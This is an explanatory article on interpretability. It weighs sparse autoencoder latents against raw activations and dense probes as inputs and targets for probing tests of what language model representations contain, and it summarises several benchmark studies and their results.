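# Sparse Features as Probe Targets in Tests of What a Neural Network's Representations Contain

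## What a recoverability test measures and which units it can use

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. A language model, for instance, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of hundreds or thousands of activations for each token at every layer. Training shapes these activations to predict the next token, but it doesn't label which of them relate to grammar, topic or language. A recoverability test measures whether a simple predictor can determine a given property of the input from such a list.

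Researchers usually call recoverability testing "probing." For most of its history, they probed the network's activations directly. More recently, many have probed sparse features, which a second network learns from the activations. Researchers disagree about whether this helps and what kind of predictor to use.

### The parts of the experiment

The experimenter freezes the weights of a trained model. Running the model on a text produces a representation h, the vector of activations at one layer and one position. Each text also has a target, which may be a human label, such as 1 for French and 0 for any other language, or a number that another system computes. The experimenter trains a small predictor, called a probe, to recover the target from h. The reader class is the set of functions that training may choose from, which may be linear maps, small neural networks, or procedures that solve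 a new optimization problem for each input.

Recoverability is how well a probe of the stated class predicts the target from h on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. The score excludes training examples because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit them by memorizing them.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the test on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They fed the texts to two open language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In their standard setup, they trained each probe on up to 1,024 examples. They chose its settings by cross-validation and scored it on a separate test set, which held 1,945 examples on average. A good score does not show that the model uses the property, and even showing that the model has learned to represent it requires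 control experiments.

### Neurons, the residual stream and superposition

The obvious units to read are the ones built into the architecture. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a running sum called the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. Each layer reads from it and adds its own output. Some layers contain neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a single number. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that single neurons are more likely to be meaningful because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such step, so there is no reason to expect any one of its coordinates to be meaningful alone.

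Neurons are often poor units for a recoverability test because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in small artificial networks. Suppose that the model represents n features, that is, properties or variables such as "is written in French", and that feature i has the value a<sub>i</sub> and its own direction w<sub>i</sub> in activation space. The representation is then a weighted sum:

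$$h = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_n w_n$$

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than d features as directions in that space, some of the directions must overlap, and reading along one also picks up part of the features that overlap with it. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, because two overlapping features are then seldom active on the same input.

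In this formula, a single neuron's activation is one coordinate of h, so it sums contributions from every active feature whose direction has a component along that coordinate. With ten times as many features as neurons, most neurons will respond to several features, which may be unrelated.

However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the counterexample of two features stored at right angles in a layer of two neurons. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions still do not overlap and no information is lost. With or without superposition, the neuron is a poor unit because the feature directions do not line up with the neuron axes, and the remedy is to look for the directions.

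### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such directions from a large collection of activations, without labels. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, it has two halves. An encoder f turns the activation vector into a code z, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the code:

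$$z = f(h), \qquad \hat{h} = b + Dz$$

Here b is a constant offset and D is a matrix whose columns are the learned directions. The set of columns is the dictionary. Each coordinate of z is a latent, and its value states how much of the matching column goes into the reconstruction. Training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, Ω(z) is a penalty that grows as more latents are active or as their values rise, and λ sets the balance between the two. The code is usually much longer than h, but only a few of its entries differ from zero on any one input. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

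This objective does not reward latents for matching the features that the model really has, so a latent is an estimate of a feature and may not match one.

The encoder first computes a provisional score for every latent, a weighted sum of the entries of h plus an offset. Three common designs differ in how they decide which latents fire:

- ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the others to zero.
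- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and keeps a score, unaltered, only where it exceeds that threshold.
- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest scores on each input and sets the others to zero.

The choice of activation function matters because it determines when a latent counts as active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent whose score is high when its feature is present and low, but still slightly positive, when the feature is absent. With ReLU, the latent is active in both cases. Lowering the offset removes the false activations, but it also makes the latent understate the feature when it is present. A separate threshold avoids this trade-off. With TopK, whether a latent is active depends on how highly all the others score on the same input.

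### Probes that read only a few units

A dense probe can put weight on every coordinate of the raw vector, while a k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use only k neurons or latents. (This k is unrelated to the number of latents that a TopK encoder keeps.) The restriction lets experimenters use the probe to search for units that track a property. If a probe with k = 1 succeeds, the experimenter has found a single such unit and can then check what else activates it.

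The hard part is choosing the k units. An SAE with 16,384 latents offers roughly 10<sup>19</sup> different sets of five, far too many to try. The usual shortcut, which Kantamneni and colleagues state as a formula, ranks the latents one at a time. Write μ<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> for the mean activation of latent i over the training examples that have the property, and μ<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> for its mean over those that lack it. The score of latent i is

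$$s_i = \lvert \mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-} \rvert$$

which is the absolute difference between the two means. The experimenter keeps the k latents with the largest scores and fits a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier that outputs a probability, to those alone.

This rule takes little compute, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) chose it for *SAEBench* because earlier work had found it comparable to more elaborate methods. But it doesn't correct for scale, so a latent with large values can outrank a more reliable one with small values. It also judges each latent separately, so it may pick five latents that all carry the same information. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) instead trained a probe on all the latents, penalizing the size of its weights, and kept the k latents with the largest weights. Gao and colleagues fitted a separate one-latent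 probe to every latent in the dictionary and recorded the best.

Researchers now also use k-sparse probing to test SAEs themselves, reasoning that a good dictionary should give familiar concepts their own latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAE quality metrics and judged the k-sparse probing version built on the 113 datasets the most reliable. Five runs on one SAE with k = 1 gave a mean accuracy of 0.763 with a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the metric still distinguished poorly between variants of the same SAE design.

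### From many tokens to one vector

A text has many tokens, each with its own activation vector, but the label often applies to the whole text. The experimenter therefore needs a rule for reducing these vectors to one.

Last-token probing uses only the final position. Kantamneni and colleagues chose it because information flows forward through the text in most language models, so the final position can draw on everything before it. Mean pooling averages each coordinate over all tokens, and max pooling takes each coordinate's highest value in the text. If a latent has the value 5 on one token in a text of 50 tokens and 0 elsewhere, max pooling returns 5 and mean pooling returns 0.1. Last-token probing returns 0 unless that token is last.

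Max pooling thus suits a property that appears in one place, and mean pooling suits one that runs through the whole text. Karvonen and colleagues tried both on tasks such as identifying a document's language, and chose mean pooling because it was slightly more accurate. Pooling also loses detail. Gurnee and colleagues point out that, after averaging, a neuron that responds to French nouns looks much like one that responds to French in general.

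### Scores

Five scores recur in this literature.

- Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly.
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true positives that it finds).
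- Cross-entropy is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer, so lower is better.
- R-squared, for targets that are numbers, is the share of the target's variance that the probe accounts for: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

Accuracy, AUC and F1 can disagree sharply when the target is rare. If ten of 1,000 texts are in French, a probe that always answers "not French" has an accuracy of 99 percent, but an AUC of 0.5 (chance level) and an F1 of zero. Most sparse features are inactive on most inputs, so high accuracy alone is little evidence that a probe can recover them.

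### Recoverability is relative to a reader class

A cipher shows why no score belongs to the representation alone. An intercepted message in code contains the enemy's plans, in the sense that unlimited computation would extract them, yet it is useless to someone who cannot break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example. Shannon's information theory, the standard mathematical account of information, assumes a reader without limits. Xu and colleagues restrict the reader to a family V of allowed predictors and define

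$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{g \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g[X](Y)\right]$$

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

In a probing experiment, X is the representation, Y is the target and V is the reader class. The term g[X](Y) is the probability that predictor g assigns to the true answer after seeing X. The first line is the lowest cross-entropy that any reader in the class can approach. The second, the V-information, is how far this falls below the cross-entropy of the best guess a reader could make without seeing X. If the target is whether a text is French, and half of the texts are, the best guess without X has a cross-entropy of one bit per text. A probe that lowers the held-out cross-entropy to 0.2 bits shows about 0.8 bits of usable information, and a better member of the same class might extract more.

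Some familiar measures are special cases of V-information. It equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible function, and R-squared multiplied by the variance of the target if V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise.

Processing data can increase its V-information about a property, as decrypting an encrypted message does, whereas in Shannon's theory processing can never add information about anything else. A later layer may therefore score higher than the earlier layer it was computed from, because the intervening steps put the property into a form that the probe can use.

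Even when features are stored linearly, a linear reader can recover them much less accurately than a nonlinear one. Shi and colleagues store two features in a single number, h = a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub>, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The best linear reader reaches an R-squared of exactly 0.5 for either feature, however rare the features are. A reader that applies a ReLU to h for the first feature, and to −h for the second, is wrong only when both are active. At p = 0.05, its R-squared is about 0.95.

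A low score from a restricted reader is weak evidence that a property is missing. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) define recoverability in image networks as held-out R-squared. They found that larger readers kept recovering more from layers that compress their input, and they treat their figures as lower bounds. Lamsiyah and colleagues instead use "recoverability" to mean whether an SAE finds the features that generated the data.

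### The two roles of a sparse feature

Suppose an SAE at layer 20 of a language model has a latent that fires on French text. A recoverability test can use this latent in either of two places.

A sparse feature, or latent, can be either the probe's input or its target. When it is the input, it is used in place of a neuron, and the experiment tests whether the latent, alone or with a few others, is enough to predict a human label such as "this text is French". When the latent's activity is the target, the probe must predict it from another representation, such as layer 5 of the same model or a layer of a different model. This target needs no human labels, and the result shows whether the other representation carries what the latent responds to. The target can be binary (whether the latent fires), scored with AUC or F1, or continuous (how strongly it fires), scored with R-squared.

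The two experiments treat the latent's mistakes in opposite ways. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active almost only on French text, but that also responds to French names in texts in other languages. If a latent behaved the same way, its responses to those names would count as errors when the probe used it as input, because the human label there is "not French". When the latent is the target, the same responses become part of the correct answer, so a probe that detected French perfectly would be marked wrong on those names.

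Synthetic data remove this difficulty because the experimenter specifies the true features in advance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from a known list of features and, in one experiment, trained logistic-regression probes to predict when each of the 4,096 most frequent features would fire. The probes reached a mean AUC of 0.9999, which means they ranked active cases above inactive ones almost perfectly, and a mean F1 of 0.974. The F1 is probably lower because many of the features are rare, and a few false positives reduce precision substantially when there are few true cases. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, so the target has to come from an SAE's encoder.

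## The case for looking for properties in sparse features instead of neurons

The argument for reading latents instead of neurons is that feature directions do not line up with neurons. An SAE latent that has learned a concept's direction should therefore be a cleaner measure of the concept than any neuron, so a probe should be able to predict the concept from that latent alone.

When a probe on a single latent succeeds, the result is informative because the probe has so little freedom. A dense probe on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 weights, one for each activation at a token, and training adjusts all of them to fit the labels. The direction it finds may mix the concept with whatever accompanies it in the dataset. A one-latent probe has one weight and one offset, and the latent's direction was fixed before anyone chose the labels. The experimenter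 still picks the latent, but a choice among 16,384 candidates conveys only 14 bits. If the probe succeeds anyway, its success is mostly due to the representation and the dictionary.

An experimenter can also inspect and name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Karvonen and colleagues automated this step by having a language model write a description of each latent from such texts. A judge model then used the description to predict which of 14 other sequences would activate the latent. Latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, scored well above neurons, principal components and single coordinates of the residual stream.

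Finally, the latents are learned without labels, so browsing them can reveal properties that nobody thought to test for. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) cites a 2026 position paper in which Kenny Peng and colleagues argue that such discovery is the main use of SAEs.

All of this depends on the model representing the concept as one unit, on the SAE finding that unit, and on the human label matching it.

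### What a clean unit is worth

Suppose that half of 2,000 texts are about law, and that a latent fires on 80 percent of the legal texts and 2 percent of the others, while a neuron fires on 60 percent and 35 percent. The probe's only input is whether the unit fires.

When the latent fires, the text is one of 800 legal texts or one of 20 others, so the probability that it is legal is 800/820, or 0.976. When the latent is silent, the probability is 200/1,180, or 0.169. A probe that reports these probabilities has a cross-entropy of

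$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,0.80\ln 0.976 + 0.20\ln 0.169 + 0.02\ln 0.024 + 0.98\ln 0.831\,\right] \approx 0.32$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The same calculation for the neuron gives 0.66.

| Unit | Probability of "legal" if it fires | Probability of "legal" if silent | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 0.976 | 0.169 | 89% | 0.32 |
| Neuron | 0.632 | 0.381 | 62.5% | 0.66 |
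| None (guessing) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.69 |

Measured against guessing, the latent supplies about 0.38 nats of usable information and the neuron about 0.03, a twelvefold difference.

However, the difference is this large only for a probe that reads one unit (k = 1). If the model had about twenty neurons as good as this one, and their errors were independent, a probe that combined them would do roughly as well as the latent. Better results for latents at k = 1 therefore show that the dictionary concentrates the information in a single latent, but the neurons may still contain it.

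### From neurons to latents

Sparse probing was first used on neurons. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used it to find neurons in language models that respond to a particular context, such as one that is active almost only on French text. That same year, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and a paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models. Researchers could then use sparse probing to search SAE latents in the same way.

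Gao and colleagues did so in 2024, as a way of grading SAEs. They collected 61 yes-or-no datasets on properties that they expected a good dictionary to contain, such as sentiment or the language of a text. The score for each dataset is the lowest cross-entropy that any one-latent probe reached on it:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\log\sigma(w z_i+b)+(1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(w z_i+b)\bigr)\right]$$

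Here y is the label (1 or 0), σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and w and b are the probe's weight and offset. z<sub>i</sub> is the encoder's score for latent i before the TopK step. Because that score is linear in the normalized activations, each probe is a linear probe on the raw vector, along a direction the encoder has already fixed. The SAE supplies the directions, and a low cross-entropy means that one of them separates the two classes well.

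On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, TopK SAEs generally scored better than ReLU SAEs, and both scored substantially better than single coordinates of the residual stream. SAEs trained on GPT-4 also outscored single coordinates, and their scores improved throughout training, although training did not use the labels.

Dictionaries with more latents generally scored better. On GPT-2 small, scores improved as the number of latents active at once increased, then worsened. They were worse at 512 active latents, which is close to the 768 dimensions of the model's residual stream. Gao and colleagues note that latents in this range fire on a large share of inputs. An SAE that may use 512 latents to rebuild a vector of 768 numbers can do so largely without selective ones.

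Residual-stream coordinates are a weak baseline, because nothing in the architecture gives them individual meaning. The SAE also had more chances to succeed, because only the best candidate counts toward the score and the SAE has 32,768 latents, about 43 times as many as the 768 coordinates.

For Gao and colleagues, the major weakness is instead that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. If no latent predicts "positive review" well, the score can't show whether the SAE missed the model's unit for positive sentiment or the model has no such unit, perhaps because it represents praise for films and praise for restaurants separately.

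### Later tests with one or a few latents

Karvonen and colleagues standardized sparse probing in their benchmark, SAEBench. It has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions in biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of a document, the programming language of a file, and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut off at 128 tokens. For code files, the benchmark skips the first 150 characters, which often contain a license notice that could reveal the programming language. The probe uses one, two or five latents, and the main results use one.

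Every SAE in their study clearly beat probes that read the same number of residual-stream coordinates, which had an accuracy of 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin later ran the test five times on a Gemma Scope SAE for that layer and got a mean accuracy of 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five. Chanin estimates that a difference of less than 0.035 between two single runs with one latent is unreliable, and the one-latent lead over raw coordinates is about twice that.

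The larger number of candidates does not seem to explain the SAEs' lead by itself. Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-1B whose weights were still random. These SAEs had about 16,000 latents to choose from, yet scored close to or below the raw coordinates. But Chanin cites other researchers who found that random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing.

To check more directly what the score measures, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and compared each SAE's probing score with how closely its directions matched the true ones. At k = 1, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when the probe predicted one of the 4,096 most frequent features, but 0.01 for rarer features, which the SAEs had little room to learn. The one-latent score thus tracks the quality of a dictionary when a label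 corresponds to a single feature that the dictionary could contain.

Many human labels probably correspond to several features. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent as "capital L" or "lowercase l". For artificial properties that combine two or three features in this way, the correlation was 0.48 with one latent and 0.87 with 16. After a poor result at k = 1, researchers should therefore test more latents before concluding that the dictionary has missed the property.

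The size of the benefit also depends on the tasks. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues designed an SAE in which a latent's score depends only on how well the input, after a learned linear transformation, lines up with that latent's direction. In other designs, a latent can also score highly because its encoder weights or its offset are large. The new SAE beat both existing SAEs and the raw coordinates on the SAEBench tasks, but it improved only marginally on other SAEs on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

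The same experiments confirm that it is easy to find better probe targets than raw coordinates. Before training any SAE, Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues removed the directions with the least average effect on the model's output, keeping 1,536 of 2,304. Probes restricted to a few coordinates then scored higher on SAEBench than they had on the original vector.

### Classifiers built on the whole dictionary

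Some researchers train a classifier on all the latents at once, which is less simple than probing a single latent but still uses inputs that people can inspect. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, did this to detect jailbreak attempts, harmful prompts and toxic comments. Using Gemma Scope SAEs for three versions of Gemma 2, they summed each latent's activations over all the tokens of a text and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then classified the text from these ones and zeros.

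Classifiers using the latents reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged across classes) above 0.8. They often beat both a word-count classifier and a linear probe on the model's hidden state. Middle layers usually worked best, and the two 9-billion-parameter models averaged above 0.85. Turning the activations into ones and zeros reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the useful information was in which latents had fired.

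The comparison with the hidden state was uneven, though, because the latents came from every token and the hidden-state probe used only the last one. Summing the raw activations over all tokens would have been a fairer baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token for both kinds of probe, the dense probes did better on average.

Gallifant and colleagues also tested transfer between languages, using toxic comments in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. Classifiers did best on the language they were trained on, and the F1 for English could exceed 0.99. Those trained on English scored moderately lower on other languages. Some of the latents that predict toxicity in English must therefore also respond to toxic text in other languages, as one would expect if they track a comment's content and not only its vocabulary.

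### A category that no single latent captures

Grammar is a good test of the assumption that a concept corresponds to one unit, because linguists have labeled large amounts of text by part of speech. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, used an English corpus of about 252,000 tokens labeled with 17 tags, such as noun, verb and determiner. They ran the corpus through the open model Llama-3-8B and encoded the activations at layer 30 with an SAE of 131,072 latents.

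A probe on the latents identified the tag with 0.88 accuracy, against 0.92 for a probe on the raw layer. To test how much of this came from memorizing words, Bondielli and colleagues gave every word form a random tag and retrained the probe. It reached 0.54, so memorization alone cannot explain the result. But a probe on the model's input embeddings, which do not yet reflect the surrounding words, also reached 0.88, so a probe can evidently identify most tags from the word itself.

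They then ranked the latents for each tag by their weight in the probe and counted how many it took before at least one was active on 95 percent of the words with that tag. Prepositions and similar words took 16 latents, nouns 34 and proper nouns 60. The groups for all 17 tags together contained 498 different latents. A classifier restricted to those 498 had an accuracy of 0.87, almost the same as with the full dictionary, while one that used randomly chosen latents reached 0.24.

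The dictionary thus concentrates grammatical information in less than half a percent of its latents, but it has no single "noun" latent, and the group of latents for each tag also fires on words with other tags. On a small set of simple test sentences, the groups fired on 94 percent of the words they should have, but only 19 percent of all their activations were on words with the right tag. Many of the latents seem to respond to particular word forms and contexts. Tags that cover a few fixed words, such as determiners, may need few latents for that reason alone, even if the model has no more abstract representation of determiners.

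In a recoverability test, a one-latent probe would therefore understate how well the dictionary represents parts of speech. A probe on a few hundred latents gives a fairer score but offers less of the original advantage, because somebody has to inspect all of those latents to learn what the probe is using.

### Using named latents to check a dataset

Even if latents add nothing to a probe's accuracy, their descriptions may reveal what the probe has learned. For example, if most of the toxic comments in a dataset come from one forum and end with its signature, a dense probe could score well by detecting the signature, and its weights would not make this obvious. If the most predictive latent is described as "forum signatures", the experimenter can see the problem at once. Latents can also expose wrong labels. If a latent for insults fires strongly on a comment labeled harmless, the label may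 be wrong and is worth checking.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this on probes that did badly when the test texts differed from the training texts. One probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in another language. They took the eight most predictive latents, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. A latent for mentions of living rooms ranked first, and one for the materials of scientific experiments ranked last. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on the test sentences by 0.024. The gain on a second task was 0.052, but on a third they concluded that the probe needed all eight latents.

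They also used named latents to look for spurious cues and poor-quality data. The results looked promising at first, but simple methods without an SAE then did about as well. Named latents can therefore be used to audit a dataset, but these experiments give no reason to train an SAE for that purpose.

An experimenter can go further and delete the latents for an unwanted cue. SAEBench tests this by training a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It then zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much better the classifier does on balanced data. But the score is a poor guide to an SAE's quality. On Chanin's artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

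### When raw coordinates separate facts better

The most direct evidence against preferring latents comes from Chaudhary and Geiger's *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024). They tested whether latents separate two related facts about a city, its country and its continent, better than neurons do. They use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the residual stream.

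Chaudhary and Geiger changed the model's activations instead of training a probe to read them. Suppose some units encode a city's country but not its continent. If those units are given the values they take for Tokyo while the model processes Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Their test used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small identified correctly. For each kind of unit, they trained a mask that selects which units to swap. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the other. Leaving the activations unchanged scores at least 50, because it always preserves the other fact.

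When the researchers tried to change the country at layer 1, the coordinates scored 71. A TopK SAE from OpenAI scored 73, and three other public SAEs scored between 43 and 59. At layer 5, the coordinates scored 73, the OpenAI SAE 70 and the others between 44 and 64. Directions the researchers had trained with labels for this task scored 94 at both layers.

This is limited evidence about probes, because the model has to continue from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activations, while a probe only reads the latents. At layer 1, one SAE's reconstruction removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of the cities before any latents were swapped. That damage would not affect a probe. But it cannot explain why the OpenAI SAE, which preserved 95 percent of the knowledge, did no better than the coordinates.

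Neither the coordinates nor the OpenAI latents isolated the country in a small set of units. To change the country, the mask swapped 89 percent of the coordinates. It swapped only 1.5 percent of the latents, but that was still most of the active ones.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar result in newer models. It applied the method to Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 and added the city's language as a third fact. The replication is not fully independent, since Geiger worked on both studies. The scores below are percentages, averaged over layers.

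| Model and fact | Raw coordinates | SAE latents | Directions trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 66 | 64 | 75 |
| Gemma-2, country | 53 | 49 | 57 |
| Gemma-2, language | 54 | 53 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 68 | 64 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 53 | 50 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 58 | 55 | 63 |

The latents trailed the coordinates by 1 to 4 points in every row, but on the best single layer of Gemma-2 they were 1 point ahead for continent and language. On multiple-choice questions, where the units had to separate the position of the correct answer from its letter, the latents were 6 to 14 points behind on average.

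The last column supports one half of the case for sparse features. Directions that do not line up with the coordinates separate these facts better than the coordinates do, as the superposition account predicts. The SAEs, which had to find their directions without labels, did not find equally good ones. Even the trained directions did not capture everything that can be recovered from the activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark made substantial gains with nonlinear methods.

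## The case for probing the raw activations directly

In the experiments on cities, directions trained with labels separated country from continent better than either raw coordinates or SAE latents did. A dense probe also learns its direction from labels, so critics of sparse probing argue that latents should be compared with dense probes rather than with neurons. A neuron is a poor unit because the architecture fixes its direction in advance, whereas a dense probe can use any direction in activation space, including every direction an SAE has learned. If an experimenter already has a named property and labeled examples, the SAE is then an extra step that can lose information.

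### What an SAE can lose and what it can add

An SAE's encoder first computes a score for every latent, a = Wh + c, where W holds the encoder's weights and c its offsets. A linear probe that reads these scores with weights v computes

$$v \cdot a = (W^{\top} v) \cdot h + v \cdot c$$

which is itself a linear function of h. A dense probe could have learned the same function without the SAE.

The activation function then sets most of the scores to zero, so the result is no longer linear in h. This step discards information, because the small scores are lost and the remaining latents reconstruct h only approximately. But it can also put a feature into a form that a linear probe can use, as the ReLU did in the earlier example of two features stored in one number. The claim that an SAE can only lose information therefore holds only for a probe that can compute any function. Only an experiment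 can show whether a linear probe gains more than it loses.

Sparse probes might be expected to outperform dense ones mainly because they have little freedom to fit the training labels. With 20 labeled texts, a dense probe on Gemma-2-9B can fit almost any assignment of labels, and many of the directions that separate the training texts perfectly will fail on new texts. If a few latents carry the property, sparse probes should therefore have their best chance of outperforming dense ones when labels are few, unbalanced or wrong, or when the test texts differ from the training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues built their study around these four situations.

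### A test on 113 datasets

They read the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the dense probes did best. A dense probe could use any of five methods:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the principal components of the activations
- nearest neighbors, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
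- a small neural network

Each method had ten settings to choose from. The SAE probes used only logistic regression, on the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the two classes. These came from three Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

The dense side thus had more methods, but the researchers used test scores to decide which SAEs and which numbers of latents to keep. This slight leak of test data favored the SAE probes.

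The main comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows", imitates a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Let B be the set of dense methods and S the set of SAE probes, and let p\*(M) be the method in set M with the highest validation AUC. The value of adding SAE probes to the toolkit is

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\bigl(p^{*}(B \cup S)\bigr) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\bigl(p^{*}(B)\bigr)$$

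This value can be negative. Suppose the best dense method has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner who has the SAE probe will choose it and lose 0.02 in test AUC. The comparison therefore penalizes a method whose validation score overstates its performance on the test data. It also avoids the common mistake of training probes on dozens of SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test set.

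With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, which slightly lowered average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a dense probe with plenty of data has little need for SAE features.

In their preliminary runs, SAE probes improved when they could read more latents and when the SAEs kept more latents active on each input. Dictionary width hardly mattered. The gains from less sparsity suggest that many of these properties are not captured by just one or two latents.

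### Few labels, unbalanced classes and wrong labels

The harder conditions did not reverse the result.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
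| Label noise | 0 to 50 percent of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Shifted test texts | Eight altered test sets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because a practitioner could not have chosen a method using validation data that no longer resembled the test data.

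In some settings the selection rule picked SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets, so their poor results were not due to rarely being chosen. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favor of the SAE probe. When the researchers skipped the selection step and compared the best SAE probe directly with the dense baseline, the SAE probe still did worse on average. This suggests that the poor results were not just due to the practitioner having several SAE probes to choose from and more chances to pick a bad one.

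They repeated the first four conditions, but not the test with shifted texts, on Llama-3.1-8B with an SAE from another public collection. Again they found no improvement on average, although SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the differences were not statistically significant.

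On one dataset, a sparse probe learned fewer of the labelers' mistakes because it had less freedom to fit them. The dataset, CoLA, is a collection of sentences that people have labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. They trained probes on the original labels and scored them against the votes. Overall, a single latent, a probe on 128 latents and a dense probe were about equally accurate. On the sentences where the votes contradicted the labels, the single latent did best and the dense probe worst. The single latent must therefore have done somewhat worse on the other sentences, which means it also learned less of what the labelers got right.

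The study's most extreme imbalance was 5 percent positive examples, which is mild for detecting rare behavior. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on Gemma-2-9B with only 1 to 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. Using all the ordinary emails, rather than an equal number of ordinary and spam emails, raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045.

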